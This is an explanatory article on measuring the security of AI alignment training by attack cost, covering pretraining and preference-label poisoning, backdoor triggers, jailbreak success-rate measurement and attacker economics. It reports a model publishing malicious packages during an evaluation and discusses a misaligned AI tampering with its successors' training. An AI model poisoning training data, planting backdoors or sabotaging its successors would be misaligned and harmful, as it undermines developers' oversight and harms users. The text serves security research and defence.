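# Measuring the security of AI alignment training by what an attack would cost

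## What it means to price an attack on alignment training

In alignment training, a developer trains a model to behave as intended, which means following instructions, refusing certain requests and keeping to a stated set of values. For large language models, which learn to produce text from an enormous body of text, this takes data, people, code and machines. Together these form the alignment pipeline, which runs from the first training data to the released weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). Anyone who can tamper with part of the pipeline may be able to change how the released model behaves.

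There is no agreed unit for measuring how secure a lab's alignment training is. In 2002, security economists proposed measuring the security of ordinary software by the least an attacker would have to spend to break in. Whether that measure suits alignment training depends a good deal on who could tamper with the training and where.

### Who can reach each stage

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in text taken mostly from public web pages. Anyone who can post online therefore has some chance of getting text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied one way to do this, through public comment sections, which they detected on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from a recent web crawl.

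The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. Researchers disagree about how exposed this stage is. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat everything after pre-training as privately curated and usually safe, and assume an attacker who can tamper only with web text. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes organisations that depend on crowdworkers and open-source contributors, whose submissions are hard to vet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, write that outside contractors often supply this data and an adversary could join them, but that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied web poisoning. Each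 description probably fits some developers.

Developers then collect preference data, which records which of two answers a rater preferred. Raters, the firm that employs them, or anyone able to edit the files could falsify these records. Some developers train the model on the records directly. Others use them to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the main model to score well. Where a task has a checkable answer, an automatic grader, such as a program that runs the model's code, can supply the score instead. False preference records will distort a reward model, but someone who can edit the reward model or the grader doesn't need them. That person is most likely an employee, an intruder, or a supplier of a software component the lab uses.

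The same people could reach the training code and the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, alter them and upload the result under a plausible name. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious weights on public model hubs among the known supply-chain threats. Roughly, an attacker has to change less at later stages but has more difficulty getting access.

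Most research on tampering concerns data poisoning, adding or altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues saw this happen when they poisoned the pre-training text of a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), kept every later stage clean, and turned it into an agent that types commands into a computer. On general benchmarks after pre-training, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The finished agent issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of test requests that contained the trigger.

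### What a success rate leaves out

That 92.7% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack works. Studies of attacks report this figure most often, and it depends heavily on how the researchers count. Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if any run produced the command, because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. This is fair under their threat model (a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can reach and know), but the result isn't directly comparable with a success rate from a study that tried each request once.

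Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how repeated tries raise the chance of success. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries.

Take two models. On the first, a single try at a forbidden request succeeds 10% of the time, and on the second 1% of the time. One team tests the first model with up to 37 tries per request, and another team tests the second with up to 392. Both report a success rate of 98%. Yet an attacker needs 10 tries on average against the first model and 100 against the second, so at $2 a try the bill is $20 in one case and $200 in the other. Giving both teams the same generous limit hardly helps: at 500 tries the two rates are 100% and 99.3%. (The sums assume that every request is equally hard,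 which is false of real requests, but the direction of the error is the same.)

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. They also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 chat model, fifty times each, without any special technique, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best purpose-built jailbreak (a prompt that makes a finished model do what it was trained to refuse) had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge of what counted as success. A judge's errors can also distort a comparison. In one of their worked examples, two systems each give way exactly half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are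 60% and 46%.

An attacker whose jailbreak fails can try again in seconds, but one whose poisoned data fails has to wait for the next training run. A success rate measured across many triggered requests shows how well a planted backdoor works, but doesn't measure how many training runs the attacker had to target to plant it.

### Cost to break, and the older work factor

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) addresses packaged software, whose buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. Oracle had advertised its products as "unbreakable", but new vulnerabilities still appeared. Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, defined as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system.

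A training pipeline's cost to break is the *lowest* *expected* cost for *anyone* to attack it successfully. *Lowest* means that the cheapest attack determines the figure. If poisoning the web text would cost $50,000 and bribing a contractor $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, however much the lab has spent on filtering web pages. *Expected* means that failed attempts count, so an attack that costs $1,000 per attempt and works one time in five has an expected cost of $5,000. *Anyone* includes an employee who already has a password.

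The definition also includes the cost of discovery, which may be the largest part. *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem* (Yee, 2001) splits an attacker's effort into the hours needed to discover a weakness (*D*), engineer an attack on it (*E*) and run the attack (*X*). The first team spends *D* + *E* + *X*. A second team that already knows the weakness spends *E* + *X*, and someone who downloads the finished tool spends about *X*. The cost to break can therefore fall sharply as soon as a researcher publishes, even if the system hasn't changed. Yee adds that the total depends on the team's skill and partly on its luck, so any one measurement is a draw from an unknown distribution.

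Schechter did not present the idea as new. Cryptographers had long estimated what an adversary would pay to break a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. Computer security had its own version, called the work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) described it as a comparison between the cost of getting round a protection and the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one every five seconds without stopping would need 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. A work factor therefore means little until someone specifies the attacker.

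Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the calculation could be extended much further. An attacker can break a short password by trying every possibility, but most protections fail because someone finds a mistake in the implementation or waits for a hardware fault, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. Alignment training looks much more like these protections than like the password. An attacker has no list of possible poisoned datasets to work through, and no formula gives the time needed to find one that works.

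Stating a cost to break also requires defining "break". Yee objected to single security scores because a medical database, a public archive and a list of secret agents need protection against different things. The same is true of models. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish after a trigger with 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens (word fragments). Hu and colleagues wanted models to produce a specific harmful command, and reached a 92.7% success rate by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. With around 500,000 poisoned tokens, their largest model still obeyed the trigger some of the time. The cost to break a pipeline therefore varies with the attacker's goal and the reliability required, and a lab that quotes a single figure should specify both.

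### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Nobody directly observes the cost to break alignment training. Evidence can only put upper and lower bounds on it, and one kind of bound is much harder to establish than the other.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost of breaking the system. If a team broke it for $10,000, including failed attempts and labor, then the lowest cost is $10,000 or less. It may be far less, since the team had no reason to find the cheapest route. The main caution is that the team may have been lucky. One success on the first try is weak evidence of the average cost, so the bound needs repeated trials. The bound also no longer applies once the developer repairs the weakness, and the cost of exploiting the next one has to be estimated separately.

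A lower bound is a figure the true cost cannot fall below, so it must hold for every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. In their experiment, Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The success gives an upper bound for that goal on those models, but the failure doesn't give a lower bound, because it concerns only one design of poisoned document and a better design might need only 50.

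Lower bounds have to come from other sources, such as proofs and markets. A proof holds only within its model of the system. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes the case of seL4, an operating-system core. Researchers proved that information could move through it only as its security policy allowed, but five years later the discovery of Spectre, a flaw in the processors it ran on, showed that this property could be violated. In a market, an unclaimed reward for breaking a system suggests that nobody can break it for less than the reward.

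The remaining source is a search that found nothing, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a search provides. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful output on 0.1% of test prompts with the hypothesis that it does so on 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts, with no harmful output, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, lowering its probability from 50% to about 43%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take roughly 4,600 clean prompts, or 458 if the two rates were 1% and 0.5%. For common failures, a clean run can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, which qualifies Herley's asymmetry when the question is how often a model misbehaves under a fixed test. But an attacker is not limited to the test and searches for the rare input that works.

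Kaur's more useful result for pricing attacks concerns skilled search. Suppose a team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. A single failure by that team shifts the odds ninefold towards "strong". If a second team would break either kind 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence either way. Both teams have the same success rate on weak systems, so that rate alone cannot distinguish them. This gives some content to the idea of a well-argued search, because the argument has to show that these people, with this budget, would probably have succeeded had the system been weak. One way to show this is that they did succeed on systems with known weaknesses.

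### The units on offer

Studies of attacks on models count cost in at least six units.

- Documents, or their share of the corpus. The two readings can diverge badly. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues were 0.0035% of the training text for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, so the same attack looks 22 times smaller as a percentage.
- Labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) measures an attack by how much of the preference labelling the attacker changes. A thousand labels from one dishonest rater and one label from each of a thousand raters cost the same on this count.
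- Queries, meaning tries against a finished model. The count leaves out the work of composing them and the risk that the provider closes the account.
- Computing operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) replaces the bare success rate with the average computation an attack uses before it reaches a 50% success rate. That allows comparison across models, but the researcher who devised the attack appears nowhere in the total.
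- Hours of skilled work, as in Yee's *D*, *E* and *X*, which vary with whose hours they are.
- Dollars, the only unit that could in principle hold all the others.

Converting between them loses information at each step, as the step from documents to web pages shows. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempted comment ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three figures: 3.4% of pages accept comments, text extraction keeps 71.9% of those comments, and the developer's filters let through 5.5% of the remainder. At the resulting rate of about 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes some 190,000 attempted pages, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of those attempts fall on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to place only about 6,300 comments on the same figures, so the estimated cost changes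 about thirtyfold depending on whether those pages count as attempts.

A worse problem is that the multiplication combines numbers from different kinds of text. The 250 comes from experiments with long documents that trailed off into gibberish, and the 0.13% comes from short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 of the comments would plant the backdoor. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish poison but leaves about two-thirds of the claims planted in natural prose.

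Converting pages to dollars would require prices for accounts, automation and getting past moderators. Converting computing operations to dollars requires a date because, as Yee noted, the price of computing keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues summarise threats in a single table, which lists 250 samples for poisoning, less than $200 for removing a model's safety training, and a success rate of about 50% in ten tries for prompt attacks. They warn readers not to compare across the rows. Some of what an attacker gives up has no market price. A contractor who falsifies labels may spend nothing but risk a career, and any dollar figure for that attack is mostly a guess about what the contractor thinks the risk is worth.

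## Attacker incentives: when a cost figure predicts an attack

A lab can know its cost to break without knowing whether anyone will attempt an attack. Schechter suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is probably strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who wants money. This reasoning goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, in which offenders weigh what they would gain against the chance and size of the punishment.

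### The break-even condition

In its simplest form, which Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses for financially motivated attackers, the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost. Adding the risk of punishment, an attacker goes ahead when

*pG* − *C* − *qF* > 0

- *p* is the chance that an attempt works.
- *G* is what a success is worth to the attacker.
- *C* is the cost of an attempt, including finding the weakness and turning success into money.
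- *q* is the chance of getting caught and punished.
- *F* is the punishment, expressed in dollars.

Suppose a successful backdoor would bring in $200,000, an attempt costs $40,000 and works 30% of the time, and the attacker runs a 5% risk of a punishment equivalent to $300,000. The expected gain is $60,000, against $40,000 in costs and $15,000 in expected punishment, so the attacker comes out $5,000 ahead and should proceed. If the lab doubles the chance of catching the attacker to 10%, the attacker expects to lose $10,000, although the attack is as easy to carry out as before. A lab can therefore sometimes deter an attack that it can't prevent. *Modeling Rational Adversaries*, a dissertation partly about password cracking, makes this argument for imperfect systems in general.

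*G* is easy to overestimate. Herley points out that a thief with a stolen bank password still has to move the money out through transfers the bank can reverse, and that control of a thousand hacked computers in rich countries sold for only about $100 to $180. Finding victims worth robbing is also hard. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, they must find a visible trait 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. Someone who plants a backdoor in a widely used model likewise gains access to many users' systems, but most of those systems probably hold nothing the attacker can sell.

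Some attackers profit without stealing anything. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and Alfares, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model give needlessly long answers, which raises the cost of running it. A competitor might benefit from this, and a lab that estimates *G* from what an intruder could steal would miss that benefit.

The cost to break a system only partly predicts whether it will be attacked. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) lists four things that determine the risk a system faces: the number of potential adversaries, their incentive to attack, the risk they run, and the resources an attack requires. Two labs with the same cost to break can therefore face very different numbers of attacks.

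### One attack, many victims

In a footnote, Schechter says that his $1,000 example fails if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) analyses that case for packaged software. Many organisations install identical copies, so a thief who finds one unreported weakness can use it against all of them.

Their "serial thief" robs one victim after another. Each theft yields loot *ℓ* unless the attack fails, which happens with probability *P*<sub>f</sub>. The thief gets caught and pays *F* with probability *P*<sub>c</sub>. The expected profit from one theft is therefore (1 − *P*<sub>f</sub>)*ℓ* − *P*<sub>c</sub>*F*. Each theft also carries a probability *P*<sub>d</sub> that defenders discover the weakness and repair it everywhere. Otherwise the thief can move on to another victim and faces the same prospects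 again. If *E* is the total value of the weakness to the thief, then

*E* = (profit from one theft) + (1 − *P*<sub>d</sub>)*E*

and so

*E* = [(1 − *P*<sub>f</sub>)*ℓ* − *P*<sub>c</sub>*F*] / *P*<sub>d</sub>

Schechter's footnote follows directly. Suppose that attacks never fail, the thief never gets caught, and each victim yields $100. If each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the weakness, the thief can expect ten thefts and $1,000, which just covers the cost of the break. The weakness is worth $2,000 if the chance is 5%, which makes the attack profitable, but only $500 if it is 20%, which makes the attack lose money.

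Schechter and Smith concluded from the formula that doubling the chance of discovery halves the value of the weakness, even if defenders never catch a thief or block an attack. Halving the chance that an attack succeeds lowers that value at least as much, because the thief expects less loot but the same fine. Schechter and Smith also argued that victims who share what they learn become less attractive targets, citing an earlier study in which homes were robbed less often if their occupants seemed likely to report a burglary.

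A "parallel thief" automates the attack and hits many targets at once, before anyone can release a fix. Each additional target raises the risk of losing the whole haul, which limits how many are worth attacking. If every target holds $100 and adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief does best by attacking about 50 targets, with an even chance of keeping the loot and an expected take of $2,500. If each target adds a tenth of a point, the best number is about 500 and the expected take is $25,000. Schechter and Smith concluded that identical defences are dangerous, because a thief who has got past one adds almost no risk by attacking the next.

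### Reuse in a training pipeline

Training fits this model well. A poisoned dataset can affect every model trained on it, and a poisoned model reaches all of its users. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. If ten developers train on the dataset, the attack costs $6 per developer and a negligible amount per user of their models.

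The chance of discovery per use may also be lower than in software theft. An attacker who rarely triggers a backdoor gives the developer few chances to notice it. Under Schechter and Smith's formula, a backdoor that gains $100 per use and has a one in a thousand chance of discovery each time is worth $100,000. An attacker who triggers it against thousands of users at once would be much easier to notice. Repair is probably slower too, because a software company can send out a patch, but a model's developer has to work out what the model learned and train it away. If the weights are public, people will also go on using the old copies.

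Reuse could extend further, because developers also train models on the outputs of other models. Whether a backdoor survives that training depends on how the backdoor works. If the trigger never appears while the first model is producing outputs, the second model may have nothing to learn the backdoor from, so it would be a mistake to count every descendant of a poisoned model as a victim.

Sharing information helps less here than in Schechter and Smith's model. Bono notes in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) that when an attacker compromises a supplier, the compromise spreads to customers automatically. Customers can warn each other, which can help them catch the attacker exploiting the compromise but can't stop it from spreading. A company that builds on someone else's model is in the same position as these customers.

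A lab should therefore compare its cost to break with everything an attacker could gain through the finished model, across all its users and for as long as the tampering goes unnoticed. If the model has millions of users, the cost to break could be much larger than any one customer's losses and still be far too small to deter an attacker.

### Attackers who are not after money

Schechter and Smith modeled only outside thieves, who will not attack if they expect to lose money. The attackers that worry AI labs most are often of other kinds.

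A state may want a backdoor in a rival country's most widely used model for intelligence or sabotage. It doesn't need to sell anything, so it avoids most of the difficulties Herley describes in turning access into money. Its staff also have little to fear from foreign courts, which makes *F* close to zero. *C* still matters, because even a rich state has a limited number of skilled people and other uses for them. Cost limits such an attacker but doesn't really deter it. A cost to break of $10 million rules out states that can't or won't spend that much and makes the others choose their targets. This is why some expert ratings sort attackers by budget.

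Ideological groups resemble states in their motives but usually have far less money. Schechter and Smith observe that terrorists benefit from damage even if they don't steal anything, can spread the cost of an attack over many victims, and probably believe they have less to lose if caught. The threat of punishment is therefore a weak deterrent. A high cost still stops many of them from attacking because they can't pay it.

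An insider who can already edit the preference data or the reward model may need only a few hours, so *C* is tiny and almost all the deterrent comes from *qF*, the chance of getting caught times what they would lose if caught. A cost figure based on computing and labor is therefore of little use for insiders unless it also includes that risk. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the data might raise *q* a lot without adding to the hours an attack takes. Schechter and Smith thought insider theft was simpler to analyse than outside theft, because it typically involves one crime against one target and the defender can compare the loot with the cost to break. That doesn't carry over to training, where one insider's change can reach every user.

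The hardest case is a misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, that can tamper with the training of its successors. A dollar figure does little to predict whether such a system would attack, because it has no wages or savings to lose and the lab pays for its computing. The lab could retrain it or shut it down if it detected the attack, but how much that prospect would deter the system depends on the aims the lab has failed to control. The system's permissions and the number of steps it could take before a monitor intervened are probably more informative than any price.

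There is some evidence that an attack by an AI system can cost very little. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, reports that the AI developer Anthropic checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents that had affected real systems or organisations. In one, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published malicious software packages on a public index, and around fifteen real systems downloaded them within an hour. This happened during a test, so it is weak evidence about what the model would do for reasons of its own. But the model did produce a working supply-chain attack at almost no cost beyond that of the evaluation.

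### Whether real attackers respond to cost

The break-even condition is only useful for prediction if attackers behave roughly as it assumes. The best evidence comes from ordinary cybercrime. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) observed that mass attackers on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities listed in public databases. They argue that developing a new attack has a large up-front cost, so attackers put it off while the old one still works. They tested this on records of about two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec.

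The data largely agreed with the theory that cost shapes attackers' choices. When two attacks on a machine came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers rarely developed a second exploit for a software version they could already break into. The one clear exception was a pair of weaknesses in Internet Explorer 7, where the code for one exploit was mostly a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the extra cost was close to zero. That exception is perhaps the most persuasive detail in the study, because the theory predicts that attackers are more likely to develop a second exploit when it costs little.

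Allodi and colleagues set out the limits of their evidence. Their regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hit. The same pattern could arise if only a few people could write exploits and they were busy. The study also excluded targeted attackers, who go after a few valuable victims and have the resources to build custom attacks. Someone trying to corrupt a leading lab's training is much more likely to be a targeted attacker, so the results probably apply better to people who upload altered models to public hubs hoping someone will use them.

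If attackers stay with whatever already works, the break-even condition isn't enough to predict an attack, because a new attack has to be better than their current one as well as profitable. A lack of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a lab's alignment training is expensive to break. Breaking it could cost far less than an attack would bring in, and the lab might still see no attacks for years, then many once the older methods stopped working.

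Other studies look at the risk of punishment. *Banking system stability* (2025) compares countries before and after they passed laws against cybercrime, and finds fewer recorded incidents and smaller losses afterwards. Countries that pass such laws may well improve their security in other ways at the same time, so the laws may explain only part of the drop.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) observed the response more directly in *Assessing the Aftermath*, which follows a police campaign against websites that flood a chosen target with traffic for a fee, often a few dollars a month. In December 2022 police seized 49 of these sites' domains, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. Over half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little visible effect on attacks, and overall the campaign reduced their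 number for about six weeks at most. Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

These attackers responded to higher costs and risks, but only briefly. Many were teenagers with a mild interest in the crime, so they are a poor guide to how a state or a determined insider would behave.

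### When the attacker adapts

A price also changes behaviour in ways that a single figure doesn't capture. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) describes how offenders may move to another target or change their methods and commit the same crime. Moving an online operation takes almost no effort compared with moving a burglary operation to another city.

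An attacker who targets training could switch to a different developer. Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers may favor models for less widely used languages, where less text makes up a large share of what is online. They may also favor developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools, which would help them get past the filters, though nobody has yet measured how much. If one lab doubles the cost of breaking its training, some of the attacks it avoids may therefore shift to smaller or more open labs.

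A defence is also limited by the other ways an attacker could reach the same goal. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that retraining an openly released model to be harmful took between 1 and 1.83 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), while training a raw model to follow instructions from scratch takes hundreds to thousands of hours. It says malicious actors would therefore prefer retraining, but it infers this from the training times and didn't observe any attackers. On those figures, a defence could make retraining take a few hundred times longer before attackers switched to starting from scratch. Slowing retraining further wouldn't affect whether they ended up with a harmful model.

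Game theory offers a way to study both sides' decisions together. An evolutionary model in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) finds what one would expect, that attacks become less common as they become more expensive. Bono's model has a less obvious result. An attacker and a defender each decide how much to invest in AI, and the chance of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *x*)]

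Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests, *h* is how much the attacker's AI multiplies the force of the attack, and *x* is the effect of the defender's AI. The attacker's investment raises *h*. It also reduces *x*, because attackers target the defences they find.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of a breach, and an attacker can spend money to raise *h* from 1 to 1.2 and wipe out four-fifths of the defender's effect. If the defender has invested nothing, this spending raises the chance of a breach from 50% to about 55%. If the defender has invested enough to make *x* = 0.5, the chance starts at 40% and the same spending raises it to about 52%. The defender's investment lowers the chance of a breach whether or not the attacker spends, but it also increases the attacker's gain from less than 5 percentage points to 12. Some defence can therefore make attacking more worthwhile,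 though the attacker's return falls again once the defence is strong enough.

Bono also finds that the attacker's advantage from having many places to attack disappears if the defender can use what it learns at each place to protect all the others. He argues, without deriving it formally, that organisations will tend to spend too much on private defences, which partly just push attackers towards someone else, and too little on sharing information. The model is theoretical, and its investments are abstract intensities with no dollar values, so a lab can't use it to set a budget. But it does give a reason to doubt any cost-to-break estimate that assumes attackers will carry on as before once a new defence is in place.

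### Whether the figures need to predict attacks

*Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) made the most general criticism of such figures. It surveyed much of the work on measuring security published between 1981 and 2008, and classified it by the aspect of security addressed, what it tried to measure, its assumptions and how it was validated. The validity of most methods was unclear, because researchers had seldom compared them with data from systems in real use. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from economics and reliability engineering, such as rational actors and independent failures, without much evidence that these hold for security. Schechter and Smith's rational thief is an assumption of this sort.

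Julisch reached a similar conclusion in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications* (2009). Plausible measures can differ considerably in usefulness. For example, the average time to install a security patch and the share of systems patched within a week both seem sensible, but there was evidence that the second matters more. Julisch argued that only experiments can settle such questions.

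The work of Allodi and colleagues partly answers this criticism by testing an economic assumption about attackers on a large body of data. It doesn't test whether a system's measured cost to break predicts how often it gets attacked, and hardly any real attacks on AI training have been recorded that could be used to test this.

A cost figure can be useful without predicting attacks. Sanders, in a keynote talk on security validation, distinguished between using numbers in an absolute sense and using them to choose between designs. Julisch's definition of a valid measure requires only that more vulnerable systems score lower, so it doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or what they want. He used this approach to split a security budget between two systems. If each system attracts attackers in proportion to its value, and a dollar of security is equally effective on either, the best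 split is also in proportion to value, so a system worth half as much as the other should get a third of the budget. A manager can work this out without knowing how many attacks to expect, because that number cancels out.

The assumption about what attracts attackers is still needed, however, and it is least safe for the states and ideological groups discussed above. Ranking costs within one pipeline requires less precision. If poisoning the web text costs ten times as much as bribing a contractor, as in the earlier example, each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three and the bribe would still be cheaper. The ranking is then enough to decide where to spend next on defence, if the same attacker could use either route and both estimates count the same kinds of cost. If the estimate for the contractor leaves out the risk of prison, the order could easily be reversed.

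## Proofs: the fewest preference labels an attacker must change

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* tries to calculate the fewest preference labels an attacker must change, instead of inferring that number from attacks that worked. The attacker is a rater, or someone who can edit raters' records, and can change which of two answers a record marks as preferred, but not the answers themselves.

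### How a label reaches the model

Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a label. A reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and the usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>)

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Training finds the scores that make the recorded labels most likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model on the labels without a reward model, but in theory has the same optimum as training with one.

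Flipping a label reverses the direction in which training pushes the two answers' scores, and how far the scores move depends on how the answers differ. In the simplest version, the reward model describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. Each feature has a total, which is the sum over all comparisons of the label times the gap in that feature between the two answers. At the best weights, the model's predicted preferences give the same totals as the labels. The labels therefore affect training only through these totals, and two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. Among the sets that produce the model they want, an attacker can use the one that differs least from the honest labels.

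### The smallest change that works

Let *θ*<sub>O</sub> be the list of honest labels: 1 if raters preferred the first answer, 0 if they preferred the second, and a fraction if several raters disagreed. Let *θ*<sub>A</sub> be the labels in some attack that already achieves the attacker's aim, and let Φ be the table of feature gaps, with a row for each feature and a column for each comparison. The attacker's problem is to choose labels *θ* that

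minimise ‖*θ* − *θ*<sub>O</sub>‖ subject to Φ*θ* = Φ*θ*<sub>A</sub> and 0 ≤ *θ*<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1 for every comparison

The bars stand for the total change. The simplest choice adds up the changes across all comparisons, which amounts to counting flipped labels.

Suppose the reward model has one feature, length, and five comparisons. The gap is how much longer the first answer is than the second.

| Comparison | Gap | Honest label | Attack with three flips | Attack with one flip |
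|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of gap × label | | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The honest labels give length a weight of about +0.58, so the model favours longer answers. Flipping A, B and C changes the weight to about −0.26, so the model favours shorter ones. Flipping D alone gives the same total, and so the same model, with one flip instead of three. No attack with fewer flips can produce that model, because the total has to fall by 3 and no comparison contributes more than 3.

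The general lower bound extends this argument to many features. Write *d* = *θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>O</sub> for the original attack's changes, and *Pd* for the part of *d* that affects the totals (*P* is a projection that removes the rest). When cost is the number of flips, the minimum is at least

(sum of the squared entries of *Pd*) / (largest entry of *Pd*, ignoring sign)

In the example both quantities are 9/16, so the bound is 1, which flipping D achieves.

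An attacker would ideally make only the change *Pd*, but that can require a label below 0 or above 1. The upper bound therefore blends the two changes:

minimum ≤ ‖(*α d* + *β Pd*) / (*α* + *β*)‖, and never more than ‖*d*‖

Here *α* is how far *Pd* would push any label outside the permitted range, and *β* is how far the original attack's labels stay inside it. If even one of those labels is exactly 0 or 1, *β* is zero. The guaranteed upper bound is then just the cost of the original attack, unless *Pd* already fits within the range. In the example, this bound is 3, but the true minimum is 1. For ordinary yes-or-no labels, the lower bound is more informative than the upper bound.

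The minimum number of label changes can be far lower than the number in the original attack when there are many more comparisons than features. With *n* features and *N* comparisons, the attacker has to match *n* totals using *N* labels. If *N* is much larger than *n*, most of the changes in a carelessly designed attack have no effect on training, so the attacker can leave them out.

### What the experiments found

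For comparison, in the earlier *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a model with 7 billion parameters give longer answers. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 73.10% of prompts when they targeted the flips, and for 57.09% when they chose the 5% at random from suitable comparisons. Average length rose from 63 tokens to 86 with targeted flips and to 74 with random ones. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with targeted flips and to 13.7% with random ones. With the same number of flips, the targeted attack therefore added about twice as much length and was harder to notice because it did less damage to safety. In a backdoor version, 70.15% of answers were longer when a question began with a chosen word and 54.37% when it didn't.

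*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* took attacks of both kinds and looked for equivalents that changed fewer labels. On synthetic data with random features, it found reductions once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features. The number of label changes saved grew in proportion to the dataset for random flipping, but more slowly for RLHFPoison, probably because its flips already push in a common direction and fewer are wasted. The reduced attacks did not always reproduce the original reward model exactly, because the attacker has to round fractions in the solution to whole labels. With one rater per comparison and enough data, the resulting error was about a tenth of the attack's effect.

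The tests on real data used DPO to train three models with 3,072 to 5,120 features, starting from RLHFPoison with 5% of labels flipped.

| Dataset (comparisons) | Model | Cut in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
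| HH-RLHF (160,800) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
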